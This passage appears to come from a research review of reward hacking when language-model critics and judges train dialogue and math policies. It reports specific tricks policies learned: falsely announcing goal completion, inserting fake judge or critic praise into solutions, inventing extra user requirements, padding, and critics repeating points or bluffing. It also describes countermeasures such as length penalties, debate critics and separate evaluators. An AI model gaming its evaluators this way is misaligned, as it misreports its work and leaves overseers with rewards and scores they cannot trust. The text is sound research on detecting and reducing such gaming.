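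Such a bias can also enter RAPO through the simulated user. If the simulated user responds to any advice with thanks, the critic will rank replies that offer advice higher, and the thanks will make that ranking look justified. The team didn't test how much its results depend on the choice of simulated user.

Comparisons also provide no absolute standard. One way to turn them into rewards is to give each reply its win rate against the rest of the group. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a paper on long-form writing, uses this method as a baseline. As with ranks, the average reward in every group is fixed at one half. Gao and colleagues describe training on such rewards as a zero-sum tournament in which the policy learns to beat its own replies.

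This works well enough if the critic's preferences are consistent, but they may not be. Suppose a critic prefers warm replies to brisk ones, brisk replies to detailed ones, and detailed replies to warm ones. A policy that starts out warm gets rewarded for becoming detailed, then brisk, then warm again. Gao's team proves that training on such comparisons does not necessarily move the policy towards any fixed goal.

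RAPO's critic gives scores as well as ranks, and its average score rose during training. The average is somewhat useful for monitoring the run, provided the critic's scale stays the same from week to week, but it has no effect on the policy.

*Prioritizing the Best* avoids the problem by ranking only replies whose final answers have passed a check, so a group of wrong answers has no winner. Support conversations have no such check, and the closest substitute is to compare the policy with a fixed opponent, as CharacterArena does when it includes the model from before reinforcement learning. If the policy wins more than half of those comparisons, it has improved, at least according to the judge.

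## How dialogue models have gamed their critics during training

Several teams that trained dialogue models with critics have published examples of text from their policies that exploited the critics' weaknesses. In SOTOPIA-π, by contrast, the only sign of a problem was a gap between GPT-4's scores and human scores. The teams' policies had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might find subtler tricks.

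### Announcing success

*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* describes Adaptive Mode Policy Optimization, which trains a policy to choose how much to think before each line in SOTOPIA's role-plays. The policy chooses among four modes, ranging from answering at once to simulating several strategies and combining the results. It trains on single turns, reading a conversation up to some point and writing 16 candidates for the next line. The critic, Qwen2.5-72B, rates the character's progress towards its goal from 0 to 10, before and after each candidate.

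The reward depends on the change. If the score was s and rises by g, the method calculates g / (10 − s), the share of the remaining distance that the line covered. If the score falls, it divides the change by s instead. Either way the result lies between −1 and 1, and the method converts it to a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = ( scaled change + 1 ) / 2

If an offer raises a buyer's score from 6 to 8, it covers half the remaining distance to 10, so the reward is 0.75. A line that raises the score from 2 to 4 covers only a quarter of the remaining distance and gets 0.625. Any line that raises the score to 10 gets the full reward of 1, whatever the starting score.

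A character can score 10 without closing the deal if it convinces the critic that the deal is closed, and some policies did this. They inserted "##100% GOAL completion##" into the dialogue, repeated phrases such as "goal achieved" and "task completed", and praised both sides for doing an excellent job. Some conversations opened with the claim that the characters had already reached a consensus, and others ended with a summary of an agreement that nobody had made.

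The critic apparently took a character's claim of success as evidence of success. Training on single turns probably made the critic easier to fool, because it scores each line before the other character, such as a seller who has agreed to nothing, can object. RAPO's simulated reactions might catch some of these false claims, provided the simulated user doesn't just accept them.

Similar tricks have appeared outside conversation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a 2026 paper on agents that improve their own prompts, describes a judge that gave certain keywords too much weight. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of those keywords. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a model that was supposed to propose scientific ideas learned to submit a blank template reading "... your answer here ...". The judge had the abstract of the real paper in its prompt,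 so it filled in the missing idea itself and gave full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the data and was close to 1 by the eleventh. The team found the trick by reading outputs that had received full marks, then changed the judge.

### Which countermeasures worked

Adaptive Mode Policy Optimization multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on reply length, because its early policies wrote long replies without any better strategy. With its settings, a reply of up to 175 tokens keeps its full reward, one of 250 tokens keeps half, and one of 325 or more gets nothing. In a test without this factor, the average turn, including the policy's thinking, grew from 647 tokens to 1,617, while the goal score on hard scenarios fell from 7.85 to 7.56.

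A length rule does little about a phrase as short as "goal achieved". For that kind of gaming, the team relied on separate judges, with Qwen2.5-72B supplying the rewards in training and GPT-4o scoring the finished policy. The policy can still game Qwen, but its tricks will improve the published results only if they also work on GPT-4o.

The team also turned its list of hacks into a checklist for human annotators and found no hacking in the final policy's conversations. In blind comparisons, three annotators preferred that policy to one trained with GRPO and to one trained only by imitation. The comparison with imitation is more useful here because the GRPO policy had trained against the same critic and could have learned the same hacks. The team doesn't report how often the hacks occurred in earlier runs or what got rid of them.

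The strongest evidence of real improvement comes from NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games that measure profit, which a model can't earn by announcing success. With no further training, the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy averaged a profit of 17.94 in a buying and selling game against GPT-4o, up from 11.90 before training. The version trained with GRPO made 16.75, so most of the gain didn't depend on the new algorithm.

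### Bad turns in conversations that end well

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes OMAR, a method in which one model plays every participant in a conversation. The model trained on SOTOPIA was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When a conversation ends, GPT-5 scores each character on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, and the combined score becomes that character's reward. The algorithm passes the reward back through the earlier turns, then divides it among the tokens in each turn.

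A single reward at the end of a dialogue brings back the credit assignment problem, because it doesn't show which turns helped. The policies often repeated the game's instructions, mixed several languages or produced other badly formed text. This isn't quite the same as fooling a judge, because training would reinforce gibberish in turn 3 even if GPT-5 correctly decided that the character reached its goal.

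The same problem appeared in Werewolf, a party game in which hidden werewolves try to outlast the villagers, who vote each round to eliminate a player. The reward is based on the verified outcome, with 1 for the winning side, 0 for the losing side, and a discount for players who were eliminated early. But the same model plays both sides and one side always wins, so even if every player talks nonsense, the winners' nonsense is rewarded. Checking who won removes the judge's biases but doesn't ensure that anyone played well.

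Jiang's team used three safeguards:

- Before reinforcement learning, the policy learns by imitation from good conversations, including Werewolf games between human experts.
- GPT-5 checks whether each turn sounds natural, shows some reasoning, follows the format and avoids known kinds of degenerate text. A turn that fails gets a reward of zero, even if the conversation ended well.
- The team stops training if hacking becomes severe, if many turns fail the check, or if the policy's choice of words keeps getting more random.

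Training easily broke down without these measures. They made it possible to train usable policies, but Jiang and colleagues still list reward hacking as a significant unsolved problem. Stopping early limits the damage but leaves the incentive to game the critics, and a policy could learn to game the turn check too, since it is also a critic.

The evidence for OMAR's social skills is also weaker than that for Adaptive Mode Policy Optimization, because GPT-5 supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. The trained policy improved most on criteria that weren't part of the reward, such as seeking compromise, but GPT-5 scored those too. The Werewolf result doesn't have this weakness. With the trained model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%.

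### A judge that can see the human reply

A judge might be harder to game if it could compare each reply with a good one. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to write the next line of everyday conversations. The model wrote 16 candidates for each line, and another copy of the same model compared them with the line a person had written. It gave each candidate two scores between 0 and 1, one for similarity of meaning and one for completeness, which measured whether the candidate contained all the relevant information in the human line.

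The researchers dropped intentionality and style as criteria because Claude Opus 4.5 had agreed poorly with people on them. They kept similarity and completeness, on which Claude's scores had a correlation above 0.5 with human scores, and the small Qwen judge's scores had a correlation above 0.5 with Claude's.

The policy still learned to game the judge. It wrote very long replies, reaffirmed details for no reason and asked unnecessary clarifying questions. It also put several alternative lines in brackets and repeated recent turns word for word.

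Several of these habits make sense if the judge scores replies on completeness. Such a score penalizes missing information but not extra information, so the safest reply covers every possibility. Suppose the human line is "Saturday's fine, should I bring anything?" A reply that accepts Saturday, suggests Sunday in brackets, offers to bring food and drink, and asks about parking contains everything in the human line, though no real guest would say all of it.

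The table compares two versions of judge-based training with two methods that use the human lines directly. The log-probability shows how likely a reply the model assigns the human line to be, and values closer to zero are better. For the last column, two annotators compared 100 of each model's replies with the human ones. A model whose replies were as good as the human lines would win about half the time.

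| Training | Judge's score, out of 2 | Log-probability of human lines | Win rate against human lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation of human lines | not reported | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning rewarded for predicting human lines | not reported | −1.24 | 49.75% |

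The judge's scores rose steadily during training while the replies became less human. The fall in log-probability is not conclusive on its own, since a policy could settle on one good way of answering and make every other good answer less likely. The win rates are stronger evidence, because the untrained model won more than a third of its comparisons while the two judge-trained models won none.

### New hacks after each fix

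The researchers filtered out some of the simpler hacks and added a reward based on length, but other hacks replaced them, much as in the experiment on evolving penalties.

All the hacks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the team couldn't use for training because of its cost and rate limits. This suggests that a stronger judge would help, but it isn't a fair test of how easily a policy could game Claude, because this policy had learned its hacks by training against a small Qwen model. Training against Claude would favor hacks that exploit Claude's weaknesses, which might be different.

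Testing a judge in advance doesn't guarantee that it will be reliable during training either. The Qwen judge did reasonably well on ordinary replies, but training produced replies unlike those in the test. Even without such a shift, a small test can be misleading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software projects used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

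Some hacks are easy to detect without a judge. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on story writing, measured how often a model repeated the same phrases. The score was 11.51 for the untrained model and 13.58 after training on a judge's scores for written criteria. With the paper's own method, which uses pairwise comparisons and a curriculum, it was 7.52. A program can run this check throughout training, but it only catches repetition and would miss the stray non-English tokens that models in the same study also inserted into their stories.

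### Visible reasoning made the gaming worse

In the dialogue experiment, letting the policy reason before it answered raised the judge's score from about 1.4 to 1.8 and made the human lines much less likely. The researchers conclude that reasoning amplifies whatever the reward encourages. If the reward has a flaw, the policy can use its reasoning to find a reply that exploits the flaw.

Reasoning helped once the reward changed. In the most successful method, the policy reads the conversation and writes a thought, and the method measures how likely the human's actual reply becomes after that thought. It reinforces thoughts that score above the average for their group of 16, and also trains the policy to produce the human reply itself. The policy can't raise its reward by writing a long or flattering reply, because the method always scores the human one.

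In one example, a mother talks to a sick child. The model trained by imitation says that maybe the child should go to the doctor, which implies the child could go alone. The model trained with reasoning offers to call the doctor and stay at home.

This method needs a line from a human for every training example, and it rewards the policy for producing what people typically say. That is the right goal for a simulated user. It would be less suitable for emotional support or negotiation, where the typical reply may be poor and training is meant to improve on it.

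### Critics that game their own reward

Researchers can train stronger critics, but they often use reinforcement learning to do it, and a critic can game its reward just as a policy can.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to read two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. The usual reward only checks whether the choice matches a human label, so a critic can be right half the time by guessing. In one example, a critic correctly preferred the first of two answers about the French Revolution. It praised that answer's structure and said both were factually correct, although the human critic wrote that the second contained historical errors.

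Critics often made the correct choice but wrote a flawed critique. In a comparison with human critiques, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those made by a smaller critic trained with reinforcement learning. These flaws matter in methods such as RAPO, where the policy also learns from what the critic writes.

The team therefore added a reward for critiques that resemble human ones. Its first measure was recall, the share of the human's points that the critic also makes. The critics responded by writing far too many points, and their reward rose while their benchmark results got worse. Recall doesn't penalize superfluous points, which is much the same weakness as in the completeness score for dialogue.

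The next measure, F1, also takes account of precision, the share of the critic's points that match a human point:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / ( precision + recall )

If the human makes two points and the critic makes ten that include both, recall is perfect, but precision is only 0.2 and F1 is 0.33. The method gives the extra reward only if F1 is above 0.5 and the critic picks the right answer, so the critic can no longer get it by writing a long list.

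Later in training, however, the critics began to repeat identical points. A second example shows why this might increase their reward. A critic that makes one matching point and three irrelevant ones has a precision of 0.25, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.33. If it writes the matching point six times and every copy counts as a match, precision rises to 6/9 and F1 to 0.57, so the critic earns more reward without saying anything new.

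The team noticed that responses were getting very long and that the reward for critiques was rising while the critics chose the right answer less often. It then told the model that compares the critiques to check for repetition first. The finished 7-billion-parameter critic averaged 0.648 on benchmarks, compared with 0.616 for a version trained without the critique reward. It also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 1,633 for a critic rewarded only for its choices, so it wasn't just repeating a few phrases.

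Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict this extra reward where no human critique was available. When they left that model unchanged, it became less accurate as the critic's writing changed. Updating it throughout training kept it accurate, but this still required fresh examples with human critiques. A critic that judges another critic therefore has the same problem as the first one.

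### Whether richer rewards are harder to game

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, argue that a reward is harder to game if it scores each line of a conversation on several dimensions. In their method, GPT-4o first plays both characters in a set of training conversations. It then rates how much each line contributed to the finished conversation, from 0 to 1. The line's reward is this rating multiplied by the score for the whole conversation. For example, a line rated 0.5 in a conversation with a goal score of 8 gets a reward of 4.

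The method does the same for relationship and knowledge, puts the three rewards on a common scale, and averages them. A 7-billion-parameter reward model learns to predict the average from the conversation up to that line, and GRPO trains the policy on those predictions.

The team tested each part of this design on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, with GPT-4o as the judge and the imitation-trained model as the partner.

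| How each line gets its reward | Dimensions rewarded | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, imitation only | none | 6.76 |
| Every line gets the conversation's full score | Goal | 5.61 |
| One chosen line gets the full score | Goal | 6.64 |
| The lines divide the score between them | Goal | 6.74 |
| Each line gets its own rating | Goal | 7.21 |
| Each line gets its own rating | Relationship | 7.24 |
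| Each line gets its own rating | Knowledge | 6.93 |
| Each line gets its own rating | Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |

Credit assignment mattered, since giving every line the same reward worked worse than using no reinforcement learning at all. The final policy scored 7.81 when GPT-4o saw how the conversation ended before rating each line, but 6.69 when GPT-4o saw only what had come before.

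The case for rewarding several dimensions is less clear. Rewarding the relationship alone raised the goal score slightly more than rewarding the goal. The team's explanation is that the dimensions are correlated and good relationships help characters reach their goals. GPT-4o may also give higher goal scores to friendly conversations, which would fit the suspicion about polite concessions in SOTOPIA-π.

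The goal score also depends heavily on the exact mix of dimensions. Doubling the weight of any one of the three lowered the score from 7.81 to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding believability as a fourth lowered it to 6.30. According to the paper's main text, the weights have little impact, but these drops are about as large as the gain from using three dimensions. Some of the 7.81 may be due to a lucky combination or training run.

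Human scores are the more important test:

| Policy | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.67 |
| Sotopia-RL, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.75 |
| Sotopia-RL, three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.87 |

The goal-only policy scored higher than SOTOPIA-π by 0.37 when GPT-4o rated them and by 0.39 when people did. Adding the other two dimensions raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 but the human score by only 0.09. People scored just 28 conversations per policy, so a larger improvement could have gone undetected. Still, the human ratings are much stronger evidence for line-by-line rewards than for the extra dimensions.

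Yu and colleagues conclude that their policy doesn't hack its reward, partly because four other language models, like GPT-4o, rated it as improved. The five judges estimated the benefit of the extra dimensions at 0.56 to 0.90 points. If the human estimate of 0.09 is anywhere near right, all five were too high, and their agreement shows only that they have similar preferences.

Length could be one of those preferences. The average line had 37 words after imitation, 52 after goal-only training and 77 after training on all three dimensions. The team presents the longer lines as richer participation, and that may be partly right, but other policies in this section also grew wordier when they gamed their critics. Across all scenarios, the score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61, on a scale from −10 to 0. The knowledge reward alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, since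 a policy trained only on that reward scored −0.03.

Some results favour the three-dimensional reward. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores rose, whereas it had fallen during SOTOPIA-π's training, so GPT-4o's scores still reflected which conversations went better. The policy trained with the three-dimensional reward also did better with unfamiliar partners. It scored above the imitation-trained model with all five partners tested, whereas the goal-only policy scored below that model with two of them.

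### The hacks and the attempted fixes

| Hack | Bias or weakness exploited | Fix tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing that a goal is complete | The critic accepts claims as progress | A different judge for testing, plus human checks | Annotators found no hacking in the final policy |
| Long replies with no better strategy | Length raises the critic's score | A reward factor that falls with length | Shorter turns and a higher goal score |
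| Repeated instructions and mixed languages | One final reward credits every turn | Imitation first, a check on each turn, early stopping | Training worked, but hacking remained a problem |
| Covering every possible reply | Completeness ignores extra material | Filters and a length reward | New hacks appeared |
| Too many points in a critique | Recall ignores extra points | F1 instead of recall | Critics began repeating points |
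| The same point repeated in a critique | Copies can count as matches | An instruction to check for repetition | The final critic was more accurate and more varied |

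## The Google DeepMind debate experiment: measuring how a judge is gamed

In the SOTOPIA experiments, the evidence of inflated scores came from people who rated 28 conversations per policy. Social skill has no answer key, so checking a judge's verdicts throughout training would take a lot of human labour. Mathematics problems do have answer keys, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) used them to track a judge's errors from the start of training to the end. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model's verdicts supply the reward. Except in one comparison run, the team used the true answers only to identify the judge's errors, not for training.

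### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

The policy is a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen. The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge itself solves 66.7% of the validation problems, which the policy never trains on. The policy starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. The team wanted a judge weaker than the policy because it expects developers to use existing models to supervise the training of stronger ones.

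The main experiment compares three set-ups:

- A lone generator writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- A generator writes a solution, a critic argues against it, and the judge reads both before deciding.
- A generator writes a solution, and a program compares the final answer with the true one. This gives a rough upper limit for the other two.

The judge votes eight times on each solution. The generator's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets 1 − r. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic and judge are different models, unlike in most of the dialogue systems. The critic supplies arguments, but only the judge's votes determine the reward.

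The same policy acts as generator and critic, with different prompts, and learns from both roles. It produces private reasoning before each turn, and the judge receives only the finished text. In each debate, the method picks one turn at random, keeps everything before it fixed and samples several versions of that turn. Critiques sampled together therefore all address the same solution. Only the sampled versions contribute to the update.

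### Measuring the judge's errors

The obvious measure of a judge is the share of its verdicts that are right, but this can hide gaming. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead. It is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each solution: whether the judge accepted it and whether it was correct. An MCC of 1 means the judge is always right, 0 means its verdicts carry no information, and −1 means it is always wrong. The formula uses four counts:

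MCC = ( TP · TN − FP · FN ) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and TN is the number it rejects.

Suppose a policy writes 100 solutions early in training and 100 late in training, and 70 are correct each time. These invented figures show what gaming would look like:

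| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Reward | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.69 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Late | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |

The policy's reward has risen from 0.69 to 0.96, though it has not become better at mathematics. The judge's accuracy still looks tolerable at 72%, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) has fallen by more than two thirds. The team defines reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training.

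### Reward up, accuracy down

The lone generator gamed the judge. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on validation problems peaked early and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Set-up | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Lone generator | 72.63% |
| Generator and critic | 74.74% |
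| True answers as reward | 77.30% |

Rewarding true answers instead of the judge's votes raises the score from 72.63% to 77.30%, a gain of 4.67 percentage points. Adding a critic raises it from 72.63% to 74.74%, a gain of 2.11 points, which closes 45% of the gap.

Two points is a modest gain, but the table makes the lone generator look better than it would in practice, because the team needed the true answers to find the generator's best version. On a task without an answer key, the trainers wouldn't know when to stop and could easily end up with a later, worse version, so the stability is more useful than the higher peak.

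The team estimates a 99.87% probability that the critic really raises the peak, but says this figure is too confident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the lone generator's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. A policy that changes more slowly may take longer to learn to fool a judge. The lone generator's three runs differed only in their random seeds, so the comparison can't separate the effect of slower training from the critic's.

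The solutions are better evidence that the critic made a difference. The lone generator learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions included such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. One problem concerned the orders in which a secretary might type letters from a pile. The generator wrongly assumed that the last letter would always arrive before the others were typed, and got 128 instead of 704. It then added several paragraphs in which "Bob", the critic's name in the prompts, finds no flaws and the judge calls the logic clean. The real judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted it. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

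With a real critic present, the generator did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

Tricks like these also transfer easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, the policy rewarded for true answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller for the policy rewarded by the judge. They think this is because a judge's weakness is much the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If that holds for dialogue, a policy could learn a phrase like "goal achieved" from a few conversations and use it in every conversation.

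### Two solutions side by side

The team also tried a simpler remedy without a critic, the closest method in the study to the ranking methods for dialogue. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem, from separate attempts by the policy, and picked the better one. The winner got a reward of 1 and the loser got 0. The team hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with a wrong one.

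The policy gamed this judge, which compared solutions, faster than it gamed a judge that read one solution at a time. According to Kenton and colleagues, comparison trained the policy more efficiently towards whatever the judge preferred, but the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The experiment was preliminary: it used the full dataset with no separate validation problems, and the team did not study the solutions in detail. The test was otherwise fair, because both judges used the same data and made the same number of judgments.

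Comparing two solutions could make matters worse because the judge has to name a winner even when both are correct or both are wrong. If 70% of solutions are correct and the two attempts are independent, both are correct 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so correctness can't decide 58% of the pairs. The share would be even higher in practice, because real attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. In these pairs, the judge may choose the solution with the clearer layout or the more confident tone. A judge that reads two correct solutions separately can accept both, which gives the policy no reason to prefer the confident one.

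Larger groups have the same problem. Even a judge that ranked every correct solution above every wrong one would still have to rank the correct ones by something else, such as style.

*To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) provides evidence in favour of comparison. It tested small judges on pieces of reasoning whose quality a much stronger model had already assessed. Judges without enough capacity were close to guessing when they scored one piece alone, and all the judges were steadier when they compared two. Comparative Policy Optimization relies on the same advantage. But each pair contained one piece of ordinary reasoning and one written with a hint, so there was probably a real difference to find. The texts were also fixed, so the test doesn't show how reliable the judges would remain during training.

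### Whether the finding applies to dialogue

Comparing replies could work better in dialogue than in mathematics, because tone is part of what makes a supportive reply good but doesn't affect whether a mathematical answer is correct. A judge that chooses between two supportive replies based on tone may therefore be judging them properly. The judges in Comparative Policy Optimization and RAPO were also much larger than the policies they trained, whereas the DeepMind judge was weaker than its policy.

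Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained a policy, Llama-3.1-8B, on open-ended requests, where no program can check the reply. The policy wrote eight replies to each request, a judge compared them in pairs, and each reply's reward was the share of the others it beat. They used two judges with 8 billion parameters each, one that gave its verdict immediately and one that reasoned first. Both had been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model that was also the standard for measuring the policy's quality.

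By that standard, the policy severely gamed the judge that answered immediately. With the reasoning judge, gpt-oss-120b rated the policy highly, but the policy had learned to fool gpt-oss-120b as well. Its replies contained fake notices that the text had ended, followed by praise for the reply. They also restated the user's request with extra requirements that the reply met. GPT-4.1, the judge on a separate benchmark, tended to treat these as the user's own requirements, which counted against the competing reply. On that benchmark's creative writing tasks, the policy scored 90.8%, just below the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model.

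Inventing requirements works especially well against a judge that compares replies, because the rival reply cannot have met them. Comparison may therefore encourage its own forms of gaming. It is still unknown whether comparison speeds up gaming on open-ended tasks, as it did in mathematics. Comparing all the pairs made training about six times slower, so Liu, Yu and colleagues kept this experiment small and did not test how soon the gaming began under each method.

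### A critic that wins by length

The debate critic needed constraints too. In preliminary runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards long texts. In a post on the work, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the generator's accuracy collapsed. One would expect this, because a generator that loses every vote has nothing to learn from.

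The critic also has a built-in advantage because it reads the solution before writing, while the generator has to prepare for any objection the critic might raise.

The team fixed the imbalance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. All three limits gave similar accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, put its claims in bold and occasionally dominated the debate, but the generator's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues now think that a critic will game the judge unless the rules restrict it.

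A hundred words can be enough to expose a single decisive mistake. In one debate, the generator found the minimum of an expression by using a value at the edge of the permitted range. The critic pointed out that this value could never occur, and the judge correctly rejected the solution. A subtler error might take a page to explain, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the length limits could cause the judge to miss such flaws.

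Even within the limits, the critic was not especially honest. It was normally prompted to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because it got no reward for conceding when the judge agreed. It behaved the same way when prompted to make the strongest case against every solution. Many of its objections were genuine, such as a skipped step or an unjustified claim. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and these won an occasional vote but seldom a majority.

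The team can tolerate some of this because after training it keeps only the generator's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the facts, and they concede that their critic, with its capital letters and claims of "irrefutable" flaws, fell short. The generator and critic also share the same weights, so discarding the critic's text doesn't remove whatever the model learned from bluffing. The team did not test whether that affects the model's behaviour elsewhere.

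### Whether the critic has to learn

In another preliminary test, debates with a frozen critic did no better than the lone generator. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the generator. They also cite an earlier study with a less favourable result. In that study, which imitated training by picking the best of many sampled debates, adding a critic raised accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

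The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when the team rewarded it using the true answers, so its skill at mathematics was probably not what held it back. It improved only slowly when the reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

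*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows theoretically that learning through debate is brittle, and that a judge who is not fully reliable can reduce accuracy disproportionately. It also shows that making the debaters opponents can be worse than having them cooperate. The theory doesn't predict how much accuracy will fall with a particular judge, but it is consistent with the trouble Kenton's team had training a critic to tell the truth persuasively.

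### Spurious objections in a similar experiment

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Wells's team also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge, and the generator's accuracy also rose. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emphatic language, which led the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, to reject more correct answers as training went on. In a version with four turns, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and denounce it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

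| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Problems | Competition level, with room to improve | An easier set that the policy had largely mastered |
| Limit on private reasoning | None mentioned for the policy | 768 tokens |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Judge during training | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

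Kenton and colleagues think the easier problems forced Wells's team to weaken the policy by restricting its reasoning. That could matter because sounding outraged may be easier than finding a mistake for a critic with little room to reason. The DeepMind study also limited critiques much more tightly, which could explain the difference, given what happened in that study without those limits. The two experiments differ in so many ways that neither explanation is certain.

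A generator can improve while its judge gets worse, because training depends on how solutions fare relative to one another. Suppose the critic is so effective that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the generator learns to be correct. If the two rates become equal, the generator learns nothing useful.

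Kenton's team saw something similar when it told the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The judge performed worse, but the generator's peak accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary critic. When the team told the generator to give wrong answers, the reward soon overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to nearly the usual peak. This was a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct than one prompted to do so.

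### What a weaker judge changes

To test how much the results depend on the judge, Kenton and colleagues disabled its private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on the debate. Without a critic, the generator gamed this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator rebut the critic helped more. With the rebuttal, accuracy came close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a critic but no rebuttal. In preliminary tests, the stronger judge gained nothing from a rebuttal.

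The arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator replied with capital letters and accusations. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it could read both sides. Part of the benefit may again come from slower learning, because there are three turns to train and only about a third of each batch goes toward improving the original solution.

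Better judges also helped in other experiments, but did not solve the problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) compared twelve combinations of judge and policy, and found that policies fooled the more accurate judges less deeply. The correlation was −0.69, but with so few combinations the plausible range runs from −0.94 to −0.14. The size of the judge's lead in ability over the policy did not seem to determine how soon gaming began. Liu, Yu and colleagues ran experiments with judges that scored single replies without reasoning first. Increasing the judge from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters generally delayed the gaming and raised the policy's best result, but every policy was gaming its judge severely by the end.

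Debate has yet to show the same benefit on tasks without an answer key. A critic can show that a value is impossible, but it can't prove that a reply to a grieving user was cold, and a judge may struggle to tell a plausible complaint from a fair one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest studying such tasks with small policies and judges, using a more powerful model, kept out of training, in place of an answer key. The results with gpt-oss-120b show the risk in that plan, because an 8-billion-parameter policy learned to fool the more powerful model without training against it. The team discovered this only by reading the replies.

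## Simulated audiences and real users as critics: what wins approval

The judges in the debate experiments were asked questions that had correct answers, and the policies got them to answer wrongly. A customer who says which of two products they would buy can't be wrong in that sense, because their choice is the training signal. If customers choose exaggerated adverts, a policy trained on their choices will exaggerate, even if they report their preferences honestly.

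A high approval rate can hide two problems. The critic may be *mistaken* and would withdraw its approval if it knew the facts, like a traveller who thanks an assistant for a booking that never went through. Or the critic may have *harmful preferences* and approve knowing what it is getting, like a user who wants to hear that taking drugs again is fine. More information, such as the booking's error message, helps with a mistaken critic but not with harmful preferences, where someone other than the critic has to decide what counts as good conduct.

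### Chatbots that aim for a response

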